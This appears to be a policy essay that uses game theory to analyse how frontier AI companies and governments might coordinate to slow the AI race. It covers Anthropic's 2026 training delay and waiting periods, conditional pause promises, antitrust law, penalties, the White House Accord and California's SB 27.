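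Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking models before their release. Their limit stays fixed over time because a firm's top speed never changes. In Gan's model of two countries, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader if it cheats at the beginning, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two years. By then the leader has less than half as long to respond, though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. If the countries start level, what matters is how soon the cheating country's lead becomes decisive. If a decisive lead takes as much progress as a country makes in the first 12 months of a full-speed race, Gan calculates that a country that cheats after a two-year pause could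 make that much progress in 3.9 months.

### When faster detection backfires

Seeing a rival's actions sooner does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can stop but cannot slow down or restart. The danger ends only when both have stopped. Each firm learns, after a random delay, that the other has stopped, and each fears that the other may be a type that never stops.

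Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can help or hurt cooperation, depending on how the firms plan to stop. If one firm stops first and hopes the other will follow, faster news helps because a willing rival follows sooner. If both are supposed to stop at the same moment, faster news can hurt. Each firm is tempted to keep going until it hears that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting when the news arrives soon.

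In one of the paper's examples, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is the type that might stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the firms can still stop together, although racing forever is also an equilibrium. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, waiting for confirmation is too tempting, and the firms race forever in every equilibrium. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, news travels quickly enough for a firm to gain by stopping first, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

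A modest improvement in detection could therefore leave distrustful rivals worse off, while a large one would help them. More trust reduces this problem. If each firm saw a 50% chance that its rival might stop, and news took about 0.6 units of time to arrive, the chance that two firms willing to stop would race forever would be at most about 0.8%.

Irreversible stopping is a strong assumption for AI, since a company that pauses training can usually start again. A company that lost its researchers and sold its chips would be closer to this model. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes the opposite, that a paused company can return to full speed at once.

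### More than two firms, and disagreement about the danger

With more than two firms, racing is a poor way to punish one that breaks an agreement, because it also hurts the firms that kept their word. The temptation to race also grows with the number of firms. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. As in Schelling's argument about larger groups, each lab races harder when there are more of them. With illustrative numbers, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

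If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, the labs slow to the common pace because none can get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Still, Gan's result suggests that openness could both reduce the temptation to race and help rivals detect cheating.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate, g, whatever the firms do. If companies that slowed down moved researchers and chips into safety work, g would rise and pacing would be easier to sustain than the model implies. If safety researchers need the newest models to make progress, a slowdown could reduce g. The model also assumes that both firms can see the safety line clearly. Dasdan points out that people may not know which capabilities are dangerous until someone has developed them, so two companies could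 disagree about whether either had crossed the line.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the hazard. If A correctly puts the effective hazard at 0.9 but B believes it is 0.4, both race, as the United States and China did in the earlier example where only China feared a disaster enough to hold back. Neither firm is hiding anything, so better detection wouldn't slow them. Evidence that raised B's estimate above 0.5 would make pacing possible, though B would still need to trust A to pace too.

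## Can statements and first steps earn trust?

The easiest way for A to try to win B's trust is to promise to hold back. But in the running example, A wants B to hold back whether A itself plans to hold back or race. B's restraint raises A's payoff from 0 to 4 if A holds back, and from 2 to 3 if A races. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such a promise gives B no information, because A would make it either way. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending them does not directly change the sender's payoff or bind the sender.

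Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted this logic in 1996 but doubted that people would act on it. Under the payoffs in the first table, A would race only if it expected B to race. If A promises to hold back and thinks B will believe the promise and hold back too, A gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. Farrell and Rabin call such a promise self-committing. The same promise isn't self-committing in the prisoner's dilemma, because A gets 4 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it.

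### When promises worked in the laboratory

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the two views on 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students. They played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In the main version, one player in each pair wrote down the move they intended to make, the partner read it, and then both chose their moves.

| Game | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises kept | Both players cooperated |
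|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game, no messages | – | – | 16% |
| Assurance game, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Assurance game, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

Promises worked far better in the assurance game than Aumann's argument implies. With a trust threshold of 67%, the same as in the running example, they raised joint cooperation from 21% to 84%. They worked about equally well with thresholds of 83% and 88%. In the prisoner's dilemma, players broke nine out of ten promises, and their partners, who expected this, seldom cooperated either. A habit of honesty therefore does not explain why promises worked in the assurance game.

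The order of events also mattered. When everyone knew that senders had already made their choice, two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time, two almost never did, and the other two were mixed. An AI company that has ordered its chips and scheduled its next training run before it promises restraint is in a similar position. Its rival may suspect that the company won't change its plan and is promising restraint only to slow others down.

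Another experiment that Charness describes, by Clark, Kay and Sefton, gave Aumann's argument more support. Both players sent messages, and they cooperated 42% of the time when a player who planned to defect would gain from being believed, compared with 77% in a similar game where a defector would gain nothing. Messages still helped in the first game, where cooperation was 19% without them. When Charness used the first game's payoffs but let only one player send a written message, both players cooperated in 84% of cases. Competing AI companies all issue statements, so the experiment in which both players sent messages is the closer match, though its results are less encouraging.

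The students also knew each other's payoffs, whereas an AI company does not know whether its rival is in an assurance game, where most promises held, or a prisoner's dilemma, where almost none did. When Altman and Musk said in September that they agreed with Amodei, their words could reassure only someone who already thought the two men would rather slow down together than win alone. Similarly, Baliga and Sjöström's finding that talk can stop an arms race depends on determined racers being rare.

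Past actions can help when statements are not enough. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares games in which players could send messages with games in which they could see a partner's past actions. Messages and information about past actions both raised cooperation and payoffs, and which worked better depended on the game.

### What a costly signal has to do

Andrew Kydd argued that states can reassure each other with costly signals, which are steps that a trustworthy state would take but an untrustworthy one would find too damaging to its aims. One of his examples is Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. The cut would have been a serious setback for a government that still hoped to threaten western Europe.

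Suppose B will race unless it trusts A, so A can expect a payoff of 2 without that trust. If A has the payoffs in the first table, winning B's trust leads both to hold back and gives A 4, a gain of 2. If A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, it will race once B trusts it and get 5, a gain of 3. Because an untrustworthy A gains more from being believed, B cannot test A by asking it to waste money. Either type of A would pay 1, and only the untrustworthy type would pay 2.5. To show that A is trustworthy, a first step must reduce an untrustworthy A's payoff by more than 3 and a trustworthy A's by less than 2.

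A first step can earn trust only if it would hurt a company that plans to race more than one that plans to cooperate. A donation to safety research fails this test because it costs both companies the same. Delaying a model does somewhat better, since a company that wants to win alone values its lead more, but a short delay is unlikely to set that company back enough to deter it from faking cooperation. A company that moves its best researchers from capabilities to safety gives up more, although it can move them back.

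Admitting embedded evaluators comes closest to earning trust, provided they can see what matters and tell others. Suppose admitting them lowers any company's payoff by 1, through lost time and secrecy, and by another 2.5 if the company races, because they expose it. A trustworthy company gets 3 if it admits them and 2 if it doesn't. A company with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would get only 1.5 if it admitted them and raced, but 3 if it admitted them and held back, so it might choose to admit them and hold back. The evaluators would then have changed its incentives without revealing its motives, but its rival could still rely on it to hold back.

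A signal can also be useful even if some untrustworthy companies send it. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is trustworthy. If every trustworthy company would take a certain step and three-quarters of untrustworthy ones would too, seeing A take it raises B's estimate to 67%, just enough for B to hold back. If B starts at 40%, the step is enough only if no more than a third of untrustworthy companies would take it.

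### Small concessions and the test halt of 1963

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side in the Cold War should begin with a concession too small to endanger it. That side would announce the step in advance, carry it out on schedule so that the other side could check it, and invite a response without demanding one. It would take further small steps even if the first brought no reply, and larger ones as the other side reciprocated. It would keep enough weapons to defend itself throughout. Osgood called this "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT.

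President Kennedy tried something similar on 10 June 1963. He announced that the United States would conduct no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other states conducted none. The Soviet press published his speech, and the Soviet government stopped jamming the Voice of America, the US government's radio station. Ten days after the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

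The sequence fits Osgood's plan, but it does not prove that Kennedy's first step caused the rest. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and Kennedy announced new test-ban talks in the same speech. Both countries had also completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so the United States gave up little by halting its own. The halt was safe mainly because other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion from far away and the United States could resume testing. An AI company that waits while its rival secretly trains a better model may find out too late to catch up.

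The running example shows how small steps can help, though they can't expose every rival that intends to race. Suppose A and B split their game into a small part with a tenth of each payoff and a later part with the rest. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will hold back in both parts and a 40% chance that it will race in both. If A holds back in the small part and then copies what B did, its expected payoff is 3.12, compared with 2.4 for holding back throughout and at most 2.6 for racing throughout. A does better this way because it learns how B behaves while only a tenth of the payoffs are at stake.

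But if B has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it could cooperate in the small part and cheat in the large one. Compared with cheating at once, it would give up 0.1 in the first part and gain 2.7 in the second. Cheating at once would give B more only if the first part contained more than three-quarters of the stakes, which is too much for a small first step. Osgood's plan therefore suits rivals who race because they are afraid, but it offers much less protection against a patient rival who wants to win.

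### Anthropic's steps of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions) and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei stressed that no incident had forced the decision. This matters to rivals judging the delay as a signal, because a company that stops after an accident may have had no choice.

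The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) ("I really hope Google crushes them", a remark by a reader of Amodei's announcement), Amodei thinks that even 14 days would prevent the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a new model is used to develop its successor as soon as its own training ends. The wait would also give human researchers time to study the model.

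*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists several other steps by Anthropic. The company had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability leads. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

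He wants governments to require a much longer wait. Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate how much time each version would gain.

| | Anthropic's experiment | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the wait | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Who could change it | Anthropic | A government agency could lengthen it |
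| Delay until AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median estimates, and Lifland says the estimates for the proposed law are highly uncertain. They assume that the 14-day wait applies the whole time AI is taking over AI research, and that the wait required by the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. By the same method, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

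Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was judging the delay by its effect on a company's lead, and Lifland by its effect on when dangerous AI arrives. A delay that does little to postpone dangerous AI can still be a costly signal, because the company may lose much of its lead over a rival.

That loss is hard for outsiders to measure. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using the time for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing, someone would probably speak out. The staff transfers are harder to explain away, because a company that planned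 to race would want those people on its capability teams.

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, ABC News reports. The company had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that it was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates at the time. One day's trading does not show why investors bought. But if a delay raises a company's value, an untrustworthy company has reason to announce one too, so the delay is no longer good evidence that the company can be trusted. The rise is more encouraging for restraint itself, because a company that gains by delaying can do so without trusting its rivals.

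### Is a small step worth taking?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks Anthropic's offer of 14-day waits is hopelessly small. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, so the waits would total 84 days. He calls even this optimistic because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait, although Anthropic's researchers may go on working with older models.

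Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks Amodei wants to slow only to 85. He also objects that Amodei supports a 60-to-90-day wait but will not adopt it unless competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

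In the running example, stopping would be a sacrifice with no benefit if B were certain to race. A would get 0 instead of 2, B would get 3 instead of 2, and their combined payoff would fall from 4 to 3. Häggström's case is stronger if one fewer racer greatly reduces the danger, or if stopping persuades others to stop. His camp wants safety-minded companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", a strategy that relies partly on persuasion. A complete stop would certainly be a convincing signal, since few companies that wanted to win would imitate it. But even a trustworthy company might be unwilling to give up that much, and stopping would leave the race to companies that ignored the signal.

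A 14-day wait is weak proof of good intentions, because a company that wanted to win could observe it and lose little, or abandon it when a new model turned out to be especially useful. It has more merit as the first of Osgood's steps, because Anthropic announced it in advance, repeats it with each new frontier model and says it may lengthen the wait. But a rival could learn from this only if someone outside Anthropic confirmed that the company keeps to it.

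A company's other actions affect how others interpret its concessions. InfoQ quotes David Sacks accusing Anthropic of promoting a template law that would cover any AI model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, about 1% of what he says a real frontier model uses. Amodei had written that the rules he supports would fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. If Sacks is right about the draft, smaller competitors have reason to see Anthropic's restraint as part of a campaign for rules that would burden them.

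### Did rivals follow?

OpenAI responded within hours with its proposal for shared limits on capability, not a matching delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, covers both companies' announcements and mentions no waiting period at OpenAI. OpenAI had paused training in September, but that was too early to be a response to Anthropic's pause. InfoQ adds that OpenAI had also delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet safety requirements.

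An earlier step did bring a quick response. When Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's perplexity scores, and Anthropic published its own 12 days later. In both cases one company matched the other's openness, which is a smaller sacrifice than matching a delay and makes it easier to check later whether a rival is holding back.

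### The race to the top

Amodei's theory of why other companies might follow Anthropic does not depend on their trusting it. In what he calls a "race to the top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes the others to adopt it. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

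If customers and recruits rewarded restraint enough that a company in the running example got at least 2 by holding back while its rival raced, the company would not need to trust its rival. That is plausible for a practice that sacrifices little, such as publishing a safety technique, but much less so for a long delay.

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. In October, answering a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes the clearest case. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a few outside partners in cyber defence had access. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead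 by waiting.

The list is better evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives something up to be cautious than that its rivals follow its example. To test the race-to-the-top theory, researchers would have to compare when each company adopted a practice and find out whether the later adopters acted because they were losing recruits or customers. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators fits the theory, but he may also have wanted to prevent stricter regulation, or have planned to admit them anyway.

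Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic builds more capable models so that it can lead on safety, it also pushes its rivals to build them faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still influence others from behind, though less strongly. According to ABC News, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that in 2026 the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If rivals feel they must match that speed, safer practices have to spread quickly just to keep the overall danger from growing.

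## Can conditional promises, laws and penalties protect those who hold back?

Amodei supports a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model for AI research, but he won't impose a wait that long on Anthropic alone. A company in that position can still promise to hold back if its rivals promise the same. If the promise binds everyone who makes it, this works even in a prisoner's dilemma, where people usually break ordinary promises.

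Suppose A and B have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the running example, and each decides whether to sign a pact. If both sign, both must hold back. If either refuses, neither is bound, and both race.

| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |
| A refuses | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B signs, A gets 4 by signing and 2 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 2 either way. Signing therefore never leaves A worse off than refusing, however little it trusts B, because the pact rules out the case in which one side holds back while the other races.

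Both parties refusing is still an equilibrium, since neither can bring the pact into force alone. But A would sign if it saw any chance that B would too. If signing cost 0.1, perhaps in legal fees, A would need to see only a 5% chance.

### What the pact takes for granted

If B signed and then raced while A held back, B would get 5 and A would get 0. Suppose A will keep its word, but B will cheat unless somebody stops it. A should then sign only if it thinks enforcement is at least 50% likely to work, because signing gives A 4 if enforcement works and 0 if it fails, while not signing gives A a certain 2.

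The parties also need a trigger they all interpret the same way. If A believes the pact has taken effect and B does not, A holds back alone. And the pact has to include everyone whose racing would matter. In the earlier example, a Chinese developer raced no matter what two American companies did, and holding back together was worth only 1 to each American company. If the two companies signed a pact without the Chinese developer, each would lose 1 compared with racing.

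### Paying people to sign

Economists call this kind of offer an assurance contract. Many crowdfunding websites use one, charging backers only if the total pledged reaches a target. In 1989, Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman studied such contracts for public goods, such as street lighting, which people can enjoy whether or not they paid. In their model, everyone offers a contribution, and the organiser returns the money if the total is too small. Leaving aside some fragile equilibria, Bagnoli and Lipman found that people provide the good whenever it is worth more to the group than it costs. But in the model, people know how much the others value the good, whereas AI companies do not know how much their rivals value a slowdown.

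In 1998 Alexander Tabarrok proposed a "dominant assurance contract", in which the organiser pays those who sign if too few others do. Suppose a foundation promises 0.1 to any company that signs alone. Signing then gives A 2.1 if B refuses and 4 if B signs, while refusing gives A 2 either way. Signing is always better, so joint refusal is no longer an equilibrium. Both companies sign, and the foundation pays nothing. It should keep the promised payment small, though, or a company that dislikes the pact might sign to collect the money, expecting the others to refuse.

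### How many parties have to join?

If a pact needs every party's signature to take effect, no party can benefit by staying out, but any party can block it or demand better terms. If six companies each independently have a 90% chance of signing, all six will sign only 53% of the time, while at least five will sign 89% of the time.

A lower threshold gives each company a reason to stay out if the others sign. Suppose the pact takes effect with five signatures, and if only five companies sign, each signatory gets 3 while the outsider gets 5 by racing. If four others have signed, A gets 3 by signing and 2 by refusing, so it signs. If all five others have signed, A gets 4 by signing but 5 by staying out. Each company would like to be the one that stays out, so all of them may wait for the others to sign first.

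The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, dealt with both problems. It needed at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so no small country could block it and it could not take effect without some of the large consumers. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. In the six-company example, any trade penalty above 1 would persuade the last company to join. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol. But its negotiators faced an easier problem than the one posed by the AI race. American officials estimated that cutting the chemicals would benefit the United States even if no other country did, and manufacturers were already working on substitutes.

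The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the risk of strict thresholds. It takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. India never signed, the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even if each of the 44 had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be only 41%. The treaty still had some success, since only North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons between 1999 and 2023. But most nuclear-armed states saw little need for more tests, whereas AI companies feel a much stronger need for better models.

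An AI pact could follow the Montreal Protocol's rule and take effect once it covered, say, the United States, China and most of the world's AI computing power. If it had to wait for every country with a large data centre, it would be more likely to stall, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has.

### What Anthropic has promised, and on what condition

Anthropic came close to a conditional promise on 4 June 2026 in *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement. The company wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, treats this as a striking offer from a market leader because it concerns the company's most lucrative products.

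But "expect" makes the sentence a forecast. Anthropic did not name the rivals or give anyone the power to enforce the statement. It acknowledged that a credible pause would need rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes, and that several well-funded companies in several countries would have to take part. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Even if every frontier developer published the same sentence, each could still wait for another to stop first.

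Anthropic's earlier commitment was firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

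The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. TIME magazine reported two such commitments, one to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts and another to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The promise to delay depends on who is ahead, so a rival cannot trigger it by holding back. The promise to match is closer to the pact in the running example, but Anthropic itself assesses its rivals' efforts.

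A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had presented the original policy as unconditional. The commenter argued that the company could have written down that its promise depended on others if it had always meant that. The running example partly supports the company, because an unconditional promise to hold back yields 0 against a rival that races, while a binding conditional one yields 2. Anthropic would have a better defence if it had replaced its old promise with an equally definite conditional one. Its rivals also learned from the change that it may rewrite a commitment that becomes burdensome.

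### A pause that starts with a failed test

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more definite trigger for pausing. Under their scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate the danger and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

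A company that has to stop alone after a failed test will fall behind, so it has reason to test gently or keep a bad result to itself. Under the scheme, its rivals must stop too, so it loses much less ground by admitting the failure. But those rivals then lose time over a model that isn't theirs, and they may argue that their own models are not similar. A company that is behind might even welcome a failed test that halts the leaders.

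### Why antitrust law stands in the way

Companies that agree on a pause among themselves may be breaking American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between businesses that restrain trade. Felstead explains how it could apply to a pause:

1. A court must first find an agreement. A company that pauses on its own initiative has not made one.
2. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", which means that they will not listen to any justification.
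3. Agreements to limit output are a standard example of per se illegality, because competitors who jointly produce less can charge more. A coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.
4. Commitments, notices to rivals, checks on compliance and penalties for defectors all make a pause more credible. They also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

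A conditional promise is especially exposed, because "we will stop if you stop" is an offer that a competitor can accept.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no dealings with the companies.

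Precedent leaves some room for leniency. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the 1984 case that Felstead quotes on output limits, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because sports leagues cannot exist without some agreements between competitors, but it still ruled against the NCAA.

The prospect of a lawsuit can deter a company even if it would probably win. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue when the federal government decides not to. In the running example, suppose a pact carries a 25% chance of a judgment that costs each company 8. The expected cost to each company is 2, which cancels its entire gain from moving from a joint race to joint restraint.

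The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses three versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, and a pause that the law requires:

| Arrangement | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Formal agreement | The companies together | High, and possibly illegal per se |
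| Mutual auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each company | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Legal requirement | The legislature | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

### Changing the law without licensing a cartel

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on which pauses they would judge under the rule of reason. They have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions ask them to protect joint safety work. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

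A general exemption from competition law would be risky. If the leading AI companies could agree to release fewer models, they could charge more for the ones they already sell and claim to be acting out of caution. Customers would find it hard to tell a sincere pause from a cartel, because both reduce output. Felstead wants the law to allow safety agreements but opposes a general exemption for AI companies, favouring a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. Such a mechanism might let companies share test results and stop work after a failed test, but not discuss prices or customers.

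### How large does a penalty have to be?

A government can also leave companies free to choose and penalise those that race. In the prisoner's dilemma of the running example, a penalty on every racer has these effects:

| Penalty | Payoff for racing alone | Payoff when both race | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | No level is enough |
| 1.25 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
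| 1.75 | 3.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | None |

A penalty below 1 leaves the dilemma in place, because a company still gets more than 4 by racing against a rival that holds back. A penalty between 1 and 2 creates an assurance game with a trust threshold of 2 minus the penalty. With a penalty above 2, holding back is better whatever the rival does, so both companies get 4 instead of 2 and neither pays the penalty. Companies may therefore have an innocent reason to ask for penalties on their own industry.

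These figures assume that every racer pays. If a regulator catches only one racer in four, the penalty has to exceed 8 to have the same effect as a guaranteed penalty of 2. A fine also cannot take more than a company has, so a start-up close to bankruptcy may ignore it. An order to stop work would be more effective against such a company.

Governments may also hesitate to punish a whole industry. Suppose officials would fine a lone racer but do nothing if everyone raced. A company that expects its rival to race then has no reason to hold back, so the joint race remains an equilibrium however large the fine. A fine of 3 lowers the trust threshold to 50% and a fine of 9 to 20%, but no fine removes the need for trust. A regulator would therefore do better to commit in advance to penalising everyone, perhaps through automatic fines.

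### The White House Accord has no penalties

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 contains neither a conditional promise nor a penalty. Trump signed it, and so did Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. The signed text bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company agrees to four layers of control:

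- It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and works to ensure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks that the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports.

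Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). Basu notes that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

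The auditors check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that worked as designed. The text makes each company responsible for its own technology. It sets no limit on how fast anyone may advance, so all six companies could comply with every layer and still race each other.

The accord may still help. Outside auditors could later check compliance with a real limit, and a company that publicly promises audits and then skips them may have to answer to investors or customers. But the accord does little to change the payoffs in the running example, because a company that races loses nothing under its terms.

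### From testing models to limiting their pace

Amodei wants a law because, as he puts it, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he would require of frontier developers:

1. They would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
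2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. They would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Risk assessments and evaluators would mainly help companies and regulators see who was racing. The power to block a model would work like a penalty, since a company that raced to build one might never be allowed to use it. A limit on the industry's pace would apply to every company at once, so each could hold back without relying on its rivals' goodwill.

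In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government the power to block the deployment of dangerous AI systems, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground unsafe aircraft. By November he wanted that power to cover training and internal use as well. This matters because a company can race for months with a model it never releases, using it to develop the next one.

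A power to stop training would also give officials leverage over companies they dislike. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon and the White House show why a company might want that protection before accepting the law.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* judged in June that Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The November elections improved the ideas' chances by giving Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Stanton quotes two public policy professors who disagree about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto any AI regulation and thinks Congress probably won't have the votes to override him. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have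 seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate.

### California's attempt at a speed limit

On 7 December 2026 the California senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit the pace of development directly. From April 2027, the largest developers could use only a fixed share of their computing power for frontier AI research, and would have to wait a set period before using a new model in that research. The bill does not yet specify the share or the waiting period.

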